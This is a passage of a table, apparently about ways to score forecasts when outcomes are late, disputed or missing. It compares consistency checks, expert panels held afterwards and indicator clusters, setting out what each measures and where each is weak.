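| Consistency checks | Coherence | Late or missing outcomes, unmet conditions | Coherent but false beliefs |
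| Panel afterwards | Expert opinion | Imprecise, disputed, ambiguous and annulled questions, counterfactuals | Shared bias and hindsight |
| Indicator cluster | Accuracy on proxies | Imprecise questions and late outcomes | A weak link between the proxies and the real question |
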